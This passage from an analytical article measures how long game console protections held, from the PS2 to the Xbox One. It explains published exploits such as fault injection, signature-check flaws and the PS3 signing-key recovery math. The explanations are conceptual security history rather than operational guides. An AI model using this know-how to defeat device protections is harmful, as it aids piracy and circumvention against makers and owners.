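# How long game console security lasts: the time from launch to first break, and what explains it

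## What a break is and how its time is measured

A game console is a computer sold mainly for playing games and set up to run only software its maker has approved. Microsoft, Nintendo and Sony all lock their consoles this way, and hobbyists and pirates have got past the locks on nearly every one. Nintendo's Wii went on sale in 2006 and was broken in about a month. Microsoft's Xbox One went on sale in 2013, and its innermost start-up code went unbroken for more than twelve years. Some people attribute the difference to better engineering. Others think the long-lived consoles attracted fewer capable attackers, and still others expect anyone with physical access to a console to break it eventually. Testing these explanations requires the date of each break, which depends heavily on what counts as a break.

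### Why makers lock out their own customers

Console makers commonly sell the hardware cheaply, sometimes at a loss, and earn the money back on games, through sales of their own titles and fees that other publishers pay to release on the console. This fails if people buy the console but not the games. Microsoft's first Xbox, released in 2001, was essentially a small 733 MHz PC that eventually sold for $149. Microsoft worried that some buyers would install Linux, a free operating system, and never buy a game. It also wanted to stop people from publishing Xbox software without a licence and from playing copied discs.

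A console's security protects the maker from the owner, whereas ordinary computer security protects the owner from outsiders. The owner has the console at home for years and can open the case, solder wires to the board, read out the memory chips and buy a second console if the first one dies. The maker can still respond remotely through updates to the firmware (the console's built-in software), bans from online play, and new games that run only on an updated console (DeBusschere and McCambridge, 2012, *Modern Game Console Exploitation*). Owners then have to choose between a hacked console and one that does everything the maker advertises.

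Attackers also benefit from sharing their work. Finding a way in for the first time may take years of skilled labour, but everybody afterwards may need only a download or a cheap circuit board.

### The usual locks

The basic protection is signed code. The maker uses a secret key to compute a signature for each approved program, and the console holds a matching public key that can check signatures but cannot produce them. If even one byte of the program is changed, the check fails and the program does not start.

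Software does this checking, so an owner could try to replace it with a version that approves everything. To guard against this, console makers use a chain of trust, a start-up sequence in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running it. The chain begins with the boot ROM, the first code a chip runs, which the factory fixes in the silicon. Neither the owner nor the maker can change it after that, so a mistake in the boot ROM lasts as long as the chip does.

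Free60's *The JTAG / SMC Hack*, a technical page by the hobbyist project that brought Linux to the Xbox 360, describes that console's boot chain. A boot ROM of about 32 kilobytes inside the processor fetches a second loader from flash memory, decrypts it and checks it against a signed hash, or digital fingerprint. The second loader compares its version with a record in the hardware, turns on encryption of main memory and checks the hash of the next loader. That loader unpacks the operating system and applies any updates.

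The chain ends with the kernel, the core of the operating system, and on some consoles a hypervisor, a small program beneath the operating system that controls what the system may do. On the Xbox 360, only the hypervisor can mark memory as runnable code, so an attacker who takes over a game still cannot load their own program.

Updates let the maker repair everything above the boot ROM, provided that owners cannot reinstall the old version. To prevent reinstallation, Microsoft used some of the 768 fuses in the Xbox 360's processor to count updates; others hold keys. Installing an update burns a few of the counting fuses, which cannot be restored. At start-up, the loaders compare the count with a number in the software and do not start an old version whose number is too low.

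Homebrew is software that hobbyists write without the console maker's approval. A modchip is a small circuit that someone installs inside a console to get past its protections.

### Four events with four dates

People say "hacked" of quite different achievements. Four of them need separate dates:

- *First code* is the first public demonstration that unapproved code runs on a console, at any level of privilege. A program that enjoys only the permissions of the game it hijacked counts. The code has to run on the console's own processor, so altered firmware in a disc drive does not.
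- *System break* is the first public method that takes over the operating system kernel or something deeper, such as the hypervisor.
- *Root break* is a compromise of the boot ROM or of the signing keys, which no software update can repair.
- *Practical break* is the first method that ordinary owners could buy or install to run copied games or unapproved software.

The time to a system break is the best main measure of the four. First code can be nearly harmless, since a program limited to a game's permissions may never reach anything the console maker wants to protect. A practical break depends partly on whether someone packages a method or sells a chip. Root breaks are so rare on some designs that many consoles would have none to compare.

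The four can come years apart because they involve different parts of the machine and different amounts of labour. Taking over a game does not by itself defeat a hypervisor. A working kernel exploit may need a rare firmware version or an hour of soldering, in which case only enthusiasts use it until somebody finds an easier method. The order can also vary. Copied games came before any unapproved code on the Xbox 360, for example, because a disc drive's security may be much easier to defeat than a processor's.

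### Rules for the clock

The time to first break starts on the day of the first retail sale anywhere in the world, since attackers can import a console and share what they learn. It ends on the day somebody publicly demonstrates or releases the break, whichever comes first. An announcement without a demonstration does not count.

A private exploit does not count as a break, even if its finders later show that they had it. Most hackers do not publish the dates of their private exploits, so using the known dates would make a console look weaker just because its attackers had published theirs. Each recorded time is therefore an upper limit on how long the security held, since someone may have had a working exploit earlier and kept it private.

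Many exploits work only on certain firmware versions. These count as breaks if consoles in people's homes ran the affected version. The version belongs next to the date because the exploit may not have worked on consoles with the next update.

Makers also revise a console's hardware after launch, often with security fixes. We still measure the console's time to first break from its original launch. If a revision fixes a vulnerability, we also measure that revision's time to first break separately, starting from its first sale.

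A console without a given break is a censored observation, meaning that its survival time is known only to be at least the time from launch to the present. Leaving such consoles out would remove the most durable ones from the comparison.

### The Xbox 360 as a worked example

Microsoft began selling the Xbox 360 in the United States on 22 November 2005, and in Europe and Japan in December. Over the next nineteen years, hackers got past its protections in at least five ways.

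The disc drive was the first part of the Xbox 360 to be broken. In May 2006 a hacker using the name commodore4eva released replacement firmware for one make of drive. The console's main software relies on the drive to judge whether a disc is genuine, so a drive with altered firmware could pass off a burned copy as an original. The owner had to open the case, connect the drive to a PC and overwrite its firmware. Many did, and *Xbox 360 Fully Hacked for Homebrew* (Pavlacka, 2009) mentions reports that Microsoft had banned up to a million modified consoles from its online service. This was a practical break after about six months. It was not first code, because the console still checked the signature on the game itself, so a copy had to match the original exactly.

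On 30 December 2006, hackers publicly showed unapproved code running on the Xbox 360 with full control of the hardware. *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Anonymous Hacker, 2007) explains the flaw. Programs request services from the hypervisor by number. The hypervisor checked only the lower half of this 64-bit number but then used all of it, so an attacker could choose a number that directed it to instructions they had placed in unprotected memory. First code and system break therefore fall on the same day, 13 months after launch. *Hackers crack Xbox 360 security* (HITB, 2007) reports that Microsoft acknowledged the flaw.

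The advisory also gives unusually complete dates. Kernel version 4532, released on 31 October 2006, introduced the flaw. The finders had private proof of the exploit on 16 November. They reached Microsoft on 3 January 2007, and Microsoft released a patch on 9 January, so the flawed kernels were current for only 70 days. *Bluehat07 @ Microsoft*, a bunniestudios blog post by an acquaintance of the team, calls the work with Microsoft a constructive exercise for everyone. Full details of the exploit came out on 28 February. The time from launch to this break is therefore a little under 12 months if measured to the private proof, 13 months to the public demonstration and 15 months to the full release.

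Most of the Xbox 360's 13 months passed before Microsoft shipped the mistake that made the break possible. People then found the mistake in about two weeks, so the 13 months are a poor measure of how hard the console was to break.

After the patch, hackers had to return an updated console to a flawed kernel, which the fuses were meant to prevent. In August 2007 a hacker known as Arnezami found that one start-up check took slightly longer when a guessed byte was right. Owners could use this difference to work out the value they needed to install an old version. Microsoft blocked this method in early 2008. Even after a successful downgrade, the owner had to start the exploit from a modified copy of the game *King Kong* every time.

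The JTAG hack of 2009, named after a set of test connections on the board, removed the need for a game disc. With a few soldered wires and a rewritten flash memory, the console loaded the old flawed kernel and started homebrew in under five seconds. Domke and Steil (2009), the heads of Free60, stated on 11 August that they had been developing such a hack for some time, and that an update Microsoft had just released seemed meant to block it. A clock stops at a video, not at a statement alone. Hackaday's *snes on an xbox360* (2009) reported a video on 17 August of a Super Nintendo emulator running directly on the Xbox 360's hardware. On 30 November another programmer released freeBOOT, an altered copy of Microsoft's own system that accepts unsigned programs.

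By the definitions above, none of this is a new system break, because the JTAG hack reuses the flaw from 2006. It also fails on any console that had taken the August update. Still, it mattered much more to owners than the original demonstration did. Pavlacka wrote on the day of the freeBOOT release that nobody had bypassed the core of the console's security until that morning. That claim is wrong by almost three years, but the release is a fair date for when a patient hobbyist could keep an Xbox 360 permanently open.

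Hackaday's *run unsigned code on any xbox* (2011) reported the next attack, the reset glitch, on 29 August 2011. Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack* describes this form of fault injection, in which a very short electrical pulse on the processor's reset line is timed to make a loader's check of the next stage pass when it should fail. About one attempt in four succeeded, so the added circuit restarted the console until one did. Companies were soon selling ready-made boards. *Xbox 360 claimed to be permanently hacked* (l33tdawg, 2011) repeated the claim that no software update could block the method. According to Free60, updates cannot block it on the slimmer 2010 model because the loader under attack does not check the fuses that retire old versions.

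Whether the August 2011 attack on the Xbox 360 was a root break is debatable. It roughly meets the part of the definition about updates, because Microsoft's later updates forced the hackers to rework the method several times but never stopped it. However, the boot ROM worked as designed, Microsoft's signing key stayed secret, and the attack began one stage later in the boot process. Counting it as a root break would put it in the same class as a leaked master key, which exposes every console of a type without soldering. The strict reading is better for comparisons, and it leaves the Xbox 360 without a known root break. August 2011 is the better date for readers who care only about whether an update can undo the damage.

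Microsoft eventually stopped the glitch on new consoles with a late board revision, code-named Winchester, which disabled the signals hackers used to time their pulse and filtered the reset line. Winchester appeared about three years after the glitch became public, and its protection lasted roughly a decade.

Free60's *Bad Update Hack* dates the release of this Xbox 360 software exploit to February 2025 and states that it works on any model running the latest system version, with no added hardware. Time Extension's *You Can Now Hack Any Xbox 360 With Just A USB Thumb* (2025) confirms that this includes Winchester boards. Medley's *New software jailbreak for Xbox 360 requires only USB drive* (2025) reports that early versions took 15 to 20 minutes and that the owner had to repeat the process after every power-off. Free60's guide now allows two minutes for the exploit to run.

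Miceli (2025) describes how he found the exploit in I Code 4 Coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*. Nearly fifteen years earlier, he had gone through many of the hypervisor's system calls and found nothing of note. He tried again after seven years as a professional security engineer, and his first pass over the code also turned up nothing. He knew of just one earlier software bug in the hypervisor, so the patched version went 18 years without a public software exploit. Finding the exploit took a large part of one expert's career, while repeating it takes a USB stick and some free downloads.

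| What one asks about the Xbox 360 | Date | Time from launch |
|---|---|---|
| When could owners play copied games? (practical break) | May 2006 | about 6 months |
| When did unapproved code first run in public? (first code and system break) | 30 December 2006 | 13 months |
| When did homebrew start without a game disc? (JTAG hack) | 17 August 2009 | 3 years 9 months |
| When did a method appear that updates could not block? (reset glitch) | 29 August 2011 | 5 years 9 months |
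| When did every model fall without added hardware? (Bad Update) | February 2025 | 19 years 3 months |
| When did the boot ROM or the signing key fall? (root break) | none known | at least 20 years |

Published figures disagree for this reason. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) marks the drive firmware, the *King Kong* exploit and the JTAG hack as separate events on its timeline. DeBusschere and McCambridge write that hackers got custom drive firmware working "almost immediately". *Playstation 3 Hacking* (Steil, 2010) lists the Xbox 360 at 12 months in a table of about a dozen devices. A reader commented that the real hack of 2006 was the drive and that homebrew arrived only in late 2009. Felix Domke replied that the drive was a separate matter and irrelevant to the table, though it might deserve its own row. Steil's figure fits the private proof of November 2006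 better than the public demonstration six weeks later. The rules above count to the public demonstration, which puts the same exploit at 13 months.

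## Consoles launched from 2000 to 2006: how long each held

The first known comparison of this kind was a single slide in *Why Silicon-Based Security is still that hard* (Steil and Domke, 2007), a talk on how hackers had beaten the Xbox 360. Michael Steil showed it on 28 December 2007 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly hacker conference in Germany. The slide had a table of twelve locked devices, including a TV decoder and the iPhone. For each, it gave the launch year, the type of security, the time until someone hacked it, what the hackers wanted and what else their work made possible.

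Eight of the twelve were game consoles. Steil listed the Wii as hacked after 1 month, Sony's handheld PSP after 2, the original Xbox after 4, the Nintendo DS after 6, and the GameCube and Xbox 360 after 12. He put a question mark next to the PlayStation 2 and "not yet" next to the PlayStation 3. He gave no dates for the breaks and did not say what counts as a hack, so anyone checking a figure has to guess which event he meant.

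He updated the table twice in 2010. In *Playstation 3 Hacking* he changed the PlayStation 3 entry to 4 years, although the text of the same post puts the break at about three and a half. In December he presented the table again as a guest of fail0verflow, bushing and colleagues' group. According to a transcript that later became an exhibit in a lawsuit against Sony, Chaos Communication Congress' *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010), he first gave 4 years and then replaced it with 12 months, counted from September 2009, when Sony closed the console to Linux by selling a slimmer model that could not run it. The 12-month figure assumes Steil's explanation, so the comparison below does not use it.

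### PlayStation 2, GameCube, DS and PSP

Hobbyists announced much of their early work on forums. The break dates they commonly give for these four consoles are accurate to within a month or two at best, and should carry less weight than the dates for the Wii and the PlayStation 3.

Sony launched the PlayStation 2 in Japan on 4 March 2000, not in 1999 as Steil's table has it. Its protection against copied games was mostly in the disc drive, which checked for a mark that home burners cannot reproduce. The programs on the disc had no signature. By about 2001 shops were selling modchips that made the drive accept any disc and also let hobbyists run their own programs. In 2003 the Independence exploit removed the need for a chip by using an oversized file on a memory card to overflow a buffer in the software that runs games for the first PlayStation. The practical break and probably the first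 code came after about a year, and the system break after three and a half years at most.

Nintendo's GameCube went on sale in Japan on 14 September 2001. *Console Hacking 2008* (marcan and bushing, 2008) describes its software as totally unsigned, but an unusual disc format and encrypted start-up code kept hobbyists out. They got in through an online game, *Phantasy Star Online Episode I & II*, which accepted program code from the server it connected to. Around the start of 2003, they put a PC in the server's place and sent the console their own code. GameCube games run with no separate operating system beneath them, so this was both the first code and the system break, about 16 months after launch. Steil's figure of 12 months looks slightly too short, because the game came out only in September 2002. Chips that let the console play copied discs also existed by 2006, when their makers adapted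 them to the Wii.

The Nintendo DS went on sale in the United States on 21 November 2004. Steil listed its programs as signed and encrypted, but hobbyists got around both protections by mid-2005. Their adapter, the PassMe, sat between the console and a genuine game card. It let the real card handle the console's encrypted requests and changed only the address where the console would start running the program. The console then jumped to the hobbyists' code in a second cartridge slot. DS games also have the whole machine to themselves, so the first code and the system break again came at the same time. Small shops soon sold the adapter, so this was also the practical break. These dates fit Steil's figure of 6 months.

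Steil's figure of 2 months for the PSP fits the rules less well. Sony launched the PSP in Japan on 12 December 2004, and the first consoles ran unsigned programs from a memory card. Hobbyists worked out the file format and showed a program of their own in May 2005, 5 months after launch. Programs on that early firmware could also obtain kernel privileges, so kernel security was broken at the same time. Steil may have counted from the American launch in March 2005, which would give about 2 months. In June 2005 hobbyists released a method for the newer firmware on American consoles, and many ordinary owners used it.

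The PSP also had a root break. In August 2007 hackers released "Pandora's battery", an ordinary PSP battery with an altered serial number that made the console start in Sony's repair mode and load its first software from a memory card. Because of a flaw in the boot ROM's check, the console accepted the hackers' own software. Sony could correct the flaw only in newly made processors, so every PSP sold in the first 2 years and 8 months remained vulnerable.

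### The original Xbox

Microsoft launched the Xbox in the United States on 15 November 2001. Its 512-byte boot ROM was in the Southbridge, the chip that connects the processor to slower parts such as the drives and the flash memory. The console used a standard Intel processor, which had nowhere to store a secret, so the ROM's contents had to travel to the processor over a fast connection on the circuit board.

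Andrew Huang, then a doctoral student at MIT, built a device to read the data sent over that connection. He published the method, a clear root break, in *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang, 2002) on 26 May 2002, a little over 6 months after launch. The ROM held the key that decrypted the next loader. The Register's *MIT grad student shows how to read Xbox security key* reported that every Xbox used the same key, so extracting it from one console compromised them all.

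A second mistake let attackers use the leaked key to run their own code. Steil (2005), in *17 Mistakes Microsoft made in the Xbox Security System*, explains that the boot ROM decrypted the next loader and then checked only its last few bytes. Such a check works if a change anywhere in the loader scrambles everything after it. An early version used RC5, a cipher with that property, but Microsoft then switched to RC4, which decrypts each byte independently. An attacker with the key could therefore change everything in the loader except the last bytes and still pass the check.

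Modchips that did this appeared in the summer of 2002. The first needed 31 wires, but later ones needed nine because Microsoft had left in a factory feature that made the console start from an outside chip whenever its own flash memory looked empty. First code, system break and practical break all date from that summer, 7 to 9 months after launch. Steil's figure of 4 months is shorter, most likely because he counted to Huang's private success. The Register mentions apparent discussions with lawyers before Huang published.

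Microsoft then threw away thousands of finished Southbridge chips and made new ones with a new key and an additional check. Members of the Xbox Linux Project, to which Steil belonged, read out the new ROM about two weeks after the revised consoles appeared. They connected one pin of the processor to ground, which made it start 1 megabyte lower in memory than it should, in flash memory they controlled instead of the hidden ROM. The two weeks are the time to a private break, since the project kept the trick secret until 2005. The revision also did not fix an older flaw. If the boot ROM rejected the loader, the processor was supposed to halt, but it carried on to an address where attackers could place an instruction. Microsoft had developed the console with AMD processors, which do halt in that situation, and switched to Intel late in development.

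### The Wii

Steil's figure for the Wii needs the largest correction. *Wii Architecture* dates the console's American launch to 19 November 2006, with Japan and Europe following later. Engadget's *Wii runs GameCube homebrew* (2006) reported on 4 December that hobbyists were running GameCube programs on it with an SD card and the Action Replay, a cheating accessory for the GameCube, which puts first code at 15 days. Steil's "1 month" probably comes from this hack too, because he gave Linux as the hackers' purpose and GameCube Linux was one of the early programs to run on the Wii.

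This break bypassed little of the Wii's security. To play GameCube games, the Wii restarts in a special mode. GameCube programs had never carried signatures that Nintendo could check, so it restricted what they could access. According to The Register's *Nintendo Wii hack opens door to homebrew games* (2007), programs in this mode could not use the motion-sensitive remote and had only limited access to the rest of the system.

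Copied games came next. The Wii's drive closely resembled the GameCube's, and chip makers adapted their existing products. Deleon's *Nintendo Wii Modchip Due February 1* announced a chip called Wiinja that needed five soldered wires. Slashdot's *First Wii Mod Chip Shipping Out* (2007) reported on 6 February 2007 that a rival, the CycloWiz, was shipping for about $50. gHacks' *Wii Modchip Comparision (Wiinja, Cyclowiz, Wiikey)* explains that these chips stopped the drive from reporting to the console whether a disc was a copy. They left the regional lock on games in place. The practical break therefore came 11 weeks after launch. The GameCube programs of December 2006 were still confined to their special mode, and nobody had yet publicly run unapproved code with access to the Wii's full hardware.

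That changed on 28 December 2007, 13 months after launch, when the hacker bushing demonstrated a program using the Wii's full hardware at the end of the same talk in which Steil showed his slide. The Register credited Steil and Domke, but bushing says in the transcript of the 2010 talk that he gave the demonstration. Engadget's *Nintendo Wii fully hacked for native homebrew* (2007) called it the end of a period in which Nintendo had kept hackers away from the Wii's new hardware.

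bushing's group, Team Twiizers, had started from GameCube mode. A program there may use only 16 of the 64 megabytes in one of the memory chips, but Nintendo did not clear the other 48 when the console changed modes. The hackers used a pair of tweezers to connect the chip's address lines in ways that moved the permitted 16-megabyte window around the chip. They copied out everything in it, including the console's keys.

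Once hackers could read the system software, they found that Nintendo's signature check was wrong. The Wii compared the hash inside the signature with the hash of the program as if both were text, and a text comparison stops at the first zero byte. A signature of all zeros yields a hash of zeros, so it matched any program whose hash began with a zero byte. One program in 256 has such a hash by chance, and an attacker could give any other program one by changing a few unimportant bytes until its hash began with zero.

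The Wii's operating system, IOS, runs on a separate security processor, so running a program on the main processor does not by itself give control of the kernel. In January 2008, Felix Domke got code running beneath IOS. His blog post *Wii hacked it!* (2008) describes replacing the console's flash memory with a programmable chip that imitated it, so that he could change the start-up software in seconds. The loader, boot1, accepted an altered version of the next stage, and Domke used this access to read out boot1 and the boot ROM.

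The Wii's system break therefore dates to January 2008, about 14 months after launch, and can reasonably be counted as the root break too. Although boot1, the faulty loader, is separate from the boot ROM, the factory burns its hash permanently into the chip. The console therefore accepts no other version, and Nintendo could not repair any Wii already sold. Microsoft, by contrast, was able to replace the Xbox 360 loader that the reset glitch attacked. Nintendo corrected boot1 only on newly made consoles, after about a year. In 2010, bushing estimated that about 30 million of the 73 million Wiis had the faulty version.

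Ordinary owners had to wait slightly longer for homebrew. Engadget's *'Twilight Hack' teases homebrew* (2008) reported on 11 February that Team Twiizers had released a saved game for *The Legend of Zelda: Twilight Princess* that started unsigned programs from an SD card. Hackaday's *Digging into the Twilight Hack that brought us Wii homebrew* (2026) explains that the save gives the hero's horse a name too long for the space the game sets aside, and the excess overwrites other data. Later that month, Brown's *Nintendo Wii gains Linux port* (2008) reported a first version of Linux for the Wii's own mode. Nintendo tried to detect the altered save in June and November 2008, but marcan and bushing kept using slightly changed versions of it after both attempts. By September 2010 the Homebrew Channel, the group's program for starting other homebrew, had 1 million users.

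Published judgements of the Wii's security contradict each other. DeBusschere and McCambridge write that hackers got in "almost immediately" because Nintendo had reused the GameCube's protection. In the programme note for their talk, bushing and marcan (2008) wrote that its sophisticated design had withstood more than a year of concerted effort. The first judgement is fair for copied discs and GameCube programs, and the second is fair for the Wii's own software. On the main measure, the Wii lasted about as long as the Xbox 360, which was first broken after 13 months.

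### The PlayStation 3

Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in Japan on 11 November 2006 and let owners install Linux through a feature called OtherOS. Because Sony allowed this, running Linux was not a break. The hypervisor blocked Linux from using the 3D graphics hardware. Hackers found an early way around that restriction, which improved graphics but did not give them control of the system, and Sony closed it with an update.

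George Hotz, a 20-year-old already known for unlocking the iPhone, announced in January 2010 that he had beaten the PlayStation 3's hypervisor. The Register (2010) reported that the work had taken him five weeks and that the PlayStation 3 had until then been the only console nobody had hacked. The announcement alone would not count as a break, and Gizmodo's *Father of Jailbreak Claims To Have Hacked Playstation 3* noted that Hotz had not yet revealed how he did it. But he released the exploit within days, and Darknet (2010) reported on it that month, warning that it was not for the faint of heart.

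Hotz combined software with a soldered circuit. A program in Linux requested a block of memory from the hypervisor and then gave it back. At that moment the circuit disturbed the memory connection, so the hypervisor's instruction to cancel the program's access never took effect. The hypervisor now treated the block as free, but the program could still write to it. Hotz then had the hypervisor create new page tables, the lists that control access to memory. If one of them was placed in the block, he could edit it and give himself access to the hypervisor.

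This was both the first code and the system break, 3 years and 2 months after launch. Steil did not count it because it "did not lead to a working hack of the security system". fail0verflow's members also treated it as academic, since it was unreliable and needed awkward hardware. But they agreed that it worked, and usefulness to owners matters only for the practical break.

The practical break came in August 2010, 3 years and 9 months after launch, with a USB device called PSJailbreak. GamesIndustry.biz's *PS3 modchip banned in Australia* reported its release that month and a temporary ban on importing and selling it. Steil credits the device to the Australian company OzMods, but the court case suggests that the Australian firms only sold it. The Register's *Judge extends Oz PS3 mod dongle ban* (2010) identifies the organisation behind it as China Sun Trading Limited, which owned the bank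 account the shops had paid into. The ban had little effect. According to HITBSecNews' *Aussie court upholds ban on PSJailbreak dongle* (2010), programmers released free code for a similar hack, PSGroove, the day before the court's second ruling. They had left out support for copied games, but others soon added it.

PSJailbreak imitated several USB devices plugged into a hub. One of them reported a different length for the same data the second time the console requested it, and this mismatch let the attackers overwrite the kernel's memory. The attack did not reach as deep as Hotz's, because it took over the kernel but left the hypervisor untouched. It still opened the console to copied games, because Sony's hypervisor allowed the kernel to run unsigned code and did not check whether the kernel had changed. Steil's "4 years" is the time from launch to this device, rounded up. GamesIndustry.biz's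 *Deep Insecurity* likewise describes the console's defences as unbroken until then.

fail0verflow presented the root break of the PlayStation 3 on 29 December 2010, 4 years and 1 month after launch, in the talk at which Steil was a guest. The group first attacked the loaders that decrypt each part of the system. Every loader copied in a list of banned programs without checking the length stated in the list, so an overlong list overwrote the loader's own code. This gave the group the decryption keys, which let them decrypt Sony's signatures.

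A signature of the type Sony used consists of two numbers, R and S. The signer computes them from the file's hash, e, the private key, k, and a random number, m, that must be new for every signature. R depends only on m, and S = (e + kR)/m. Sony used the same m every time, so any two signed files have the same R, and subtracting one S from the other gives S₁ − S₂ = (e₁ − e₂)/m. Only m is unknown in this equation, so anyone can solve for it and then calculate the private key, k = (mS₁ − e₁)/R. Whoever has k can sign programs exactly as Sony does. Hotz built on this work and published the console's master key in early January 2011, according to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal.

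### What readers objected to

Readers disputed the table in the comments under Steil's 2010 post. One wrote that it compared very different kinds of hack. The original Xbox had lost its whole chain of trust, in chips that Microsoft could not update, whereas the Xbox 360 and the PlayStation 3 had kernel flaws that an update could repair. This objection is sound, although it stopped applying to the PlayStation 3 that December. Other readers asked why Steil had counted the USB device when Hotz had already reached the hypervisor. Another pointed out that the table omitted Sega's 1998 Dreamcast, which played burned discs without modification, and was told that using a console as sold is not hacking.

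The longest argument was about piracy. Steil had written that none of the hacks in the table was made to play copied games, although his own PlayStation 2 entry lists piracy as the purpose. Several readers thought most hackers wanted to play copied games and mentioned homebrew only as a cover. One said he had written such a hack and added anti-piracy measures only to protect himself.

Domke replied that people with no business interest usually make the first hack, and that companies exploit it afterwards. He named the PlayStation 2 and the PSJailbreak device as likely exceptions, and agreed that the Xbox 360's drive hack had been used for piracy from the start. He still left that hack out of the comparison. The fail0verflow speakers also left it out, giving the reason "We want to run our own code."

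Hackers' motives do not affect any of the dates, but leaving out disc drive hacks does. If drive hacks are included, the Xbox 360 held for 6 months instead of 13, and the Wii for less than 3 instead of 14. The table below lists drive hacks under the practical break.

Ranking the consoles by system break, the main measure, gives an order close to Steil's, except that the Wii moves from last place to the middle. The PlayStation 3 still lasted more than twice as long as any other console with a firmly dated system break. A dash in the table means that the event has no reliable date or no clear meaning on that console.

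| Console and first sale | Steil's figure | First code | System break | Root break | Practical break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2, 4 March 2000 | ? | about 1 year | 3½ years at most | – | about 1 year |
| GameCube, 14 September 2001 | 12 months | about 16 months | about 16 months | – | by 2006 |
| Xbox, 15 November 2001 | 4 months | 7–9 months | 7–9 months | 6 months | 7–9 months |
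| Nintendo DS, 21 November 2004 | 6 months | 6–8 months | 6–8 months | – | 6–8 months |
| PSP, 12 December 2004 | 2 months | 5 months | 5 months | 2 years 8 months | 6 months |
| Xbox 360, 22 November 2005 | 12 months | 13 months | 13 months | none known | 6 months |
| PlayStation 3, 11 November 2006 | not yet (2007), 4 years (2010) | 3 years 2 months | 3 years 2 months | 4 years 1 month | 3 years 9 months |
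| Wii, 19 November 2006 | 1 month | 15 days | 14 months | 14 months | 11 weeks |

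## Consoles launched from 2011 to 2025: how long each held

Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft launched nine more locked consoles between February 2011 and June 2025. How long they held varied even more than in the older group. Hackers publicly took over the Nintendo Switch's operating system within ten months of its launch, while the Xbox One held for more than twelve years.

By 2011, console makers generally prevented programs from writing new instructions into memory and running them. Attackers responded with return-oriented programming (ROP). They overwrite the stored addresses that tell a program where to continue after each subroutine, so the processor runs fragments of the console's own approved software in an order the attacker chose. The dates below count ROP as first code because the attacker decides what those fragments do together. Native code, meaning the attacker's own instructions,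 sometimes came much later.

A conference talk that explains a working method in detail also stops the clock here, even if the speakers release no tool.

### Nintendo 3DS, PlayStation Vita and Wii U

These three consoles could also play games made for their predecessors, and on all three that older mode was broken first. The dates come from hobbyists' releases and talks, and the earliest are accurate to within about a month.

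Nintendo launched the 3DS in Japan on 26 February 2011. Within days, cartridges that ran homebrew and copied games on the DS also worked in the 3DS. Like GameCube programs on the Wii, the programs they ran had no access to the new hardware, so they count only as first code. The system break came with the Gateway card in the summer of 2013, about 2½ years after launch. An overlong text in the DS settings let the owner take over the 3DS's settings program and then the kernel. The card could then play copied 3DS games, so this was also the practical break, but only for consoles that had missed several updates.

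The root break of the 3DS followed in December 2016, 5 years and 10 months after launch. Three hackers explained at the Chaos Communication Congress that the boot ROM did not properly check the layout of a signature. An attacker could construct a signature that made the ROM compare a program's hash with itself, which always succeeds. Nintendo had made a different mistake in the same kind of check on the Wii.

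Sony's handheld Vita went on sale in Japan on 17 December 2011. Within about three months, hobbyists were using altered saved games to run PSP homebrew in its PSP emulator, a program that imitates the older machine. The Vita's own software held until 29 July 2016, when a group called molecule released HENkaku. It worked on the newest firmware at the time and took over the kernel when the owner opened a web page in the console's browser. Others soon extended it to run copied games, so the system break and the practical break both came after 4 years and 7 months, compared with 3 years and 2 months for the PlayStation 3. At the end of 2018, seven years after launch, two hackers described the root break, in which they disturbed the supply voltage of the Vita's security processor to get control during its first start-up steps.

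Nintendo launched the Wii U in the United States on 18 November 2012, and Wii homebrew ran in its Wii mode within weeks. The system break came 13 months after launch, on 27 December 2013, when fail0verflow, the group that had broken the PlayStation 3's signatures, explained at the Congress how it had taken over both the main processor and the security processor. The group released nothing that owners could use, so other hobbyists built their own kernel exploit. People began to run copied games with it in the summer of 2015, about 2¾ years after launch. The root break came in 2023, when a hobbyist published a method that makes the console read its fuses as blank, after which it accepts unsigned start-up code.

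For all three consoles, first code says more about the age of the compatibility mode than about the new design.

### Tony Chen's claim and the PlayStation 4

In October 2019, Microsoft engineer Tony Chen gave a talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, at the company's BlueHat security conference. He wrote in the abstract that hackers had modified every earlier console to enable piracy, but that this trend "has come to an end" with the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4. By his account, both had been on sale for close to six years without anyone cracking them to enable piracy or cheating, longer than any previous console had lasted (Chen, 2019).

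Sony launched the PlayStation 4 in the United States on 15 November 2013. In October 2014, two hackers published an exploit for its web browser that let others run ROP programs on firmware 1.76, so the first unofficial code ran 11 months after launch. A researcher known as CTurt announced a kernel exploit for the same firmware in December 2015. The system break came on 30 December 2015, when fail0verflow showed the PlayStation 4 running Linux at the Chaos Communication Congress. The system had held for 2 years and 1½ months, about a year less than the PlayStation 3's.

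Few owners benefited, because most had long since updated past firmware 1.76. The practical break came two years later, in late December 2017, when a hacker called SpecterDev released a kernel exploit for firmware 4.05. By January 2018 people were using it to play copied games. Another release in May 2018 extended this to firmware 5.05.

Chen's claim was therefore wrong about the PlayStation 4. When he spoke, piracy on it had been public for 21 months and kernel control for almost four years. The historical part of his claim was also wrong, since both the PlayStation 3 and the Vita had lasted longer before a system break.

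The claim is defensible if limited to fully updated consoles. In October 2019 Sony was already distributing PS4 firmware 7.00, and no public kernel exploit worked on firmware newer than the 5.05 generation. Owners who wanted to play new releases online had to update, which removed the vulnerability. But a fully updated Xbox 360 was in the same position from early 2007 until the reset glitch of August 2011, and that console is still generally considered cracked.

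### The Xbox One

Chen was right about his own company's console, the Xbox One. Microsoft launched it on 22 November 2013, a week after the PlayStation 4, and by October 2019 no one had published a way to play copied games on it.

The first unauthorised code on the Xbox One is hard to date. From 2016 Microsoft let any owner switch the console into a developer mode and run home-made apps. Microsoft allowed this, so it doesn't count as a break, just as Linux on the early PlayStation 3 doesn't. The earliest candidate is an exploit for the console's Edge browser, which a hacker called unknownv2 released on 28 March 2017. *Microsoft Edge*, a page by tuxuser on a hobbyist research site, classifies it as remote code execution, but that seems to describe the type of flaw rather than what the released program did. According to ConsoleMods' *Xbox One:Scene History*, the program only leaked memory addresses,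 a step towards running code. The same timeline lists a file-system trick from June 2017, released four weeks after Microsoft had patched it.

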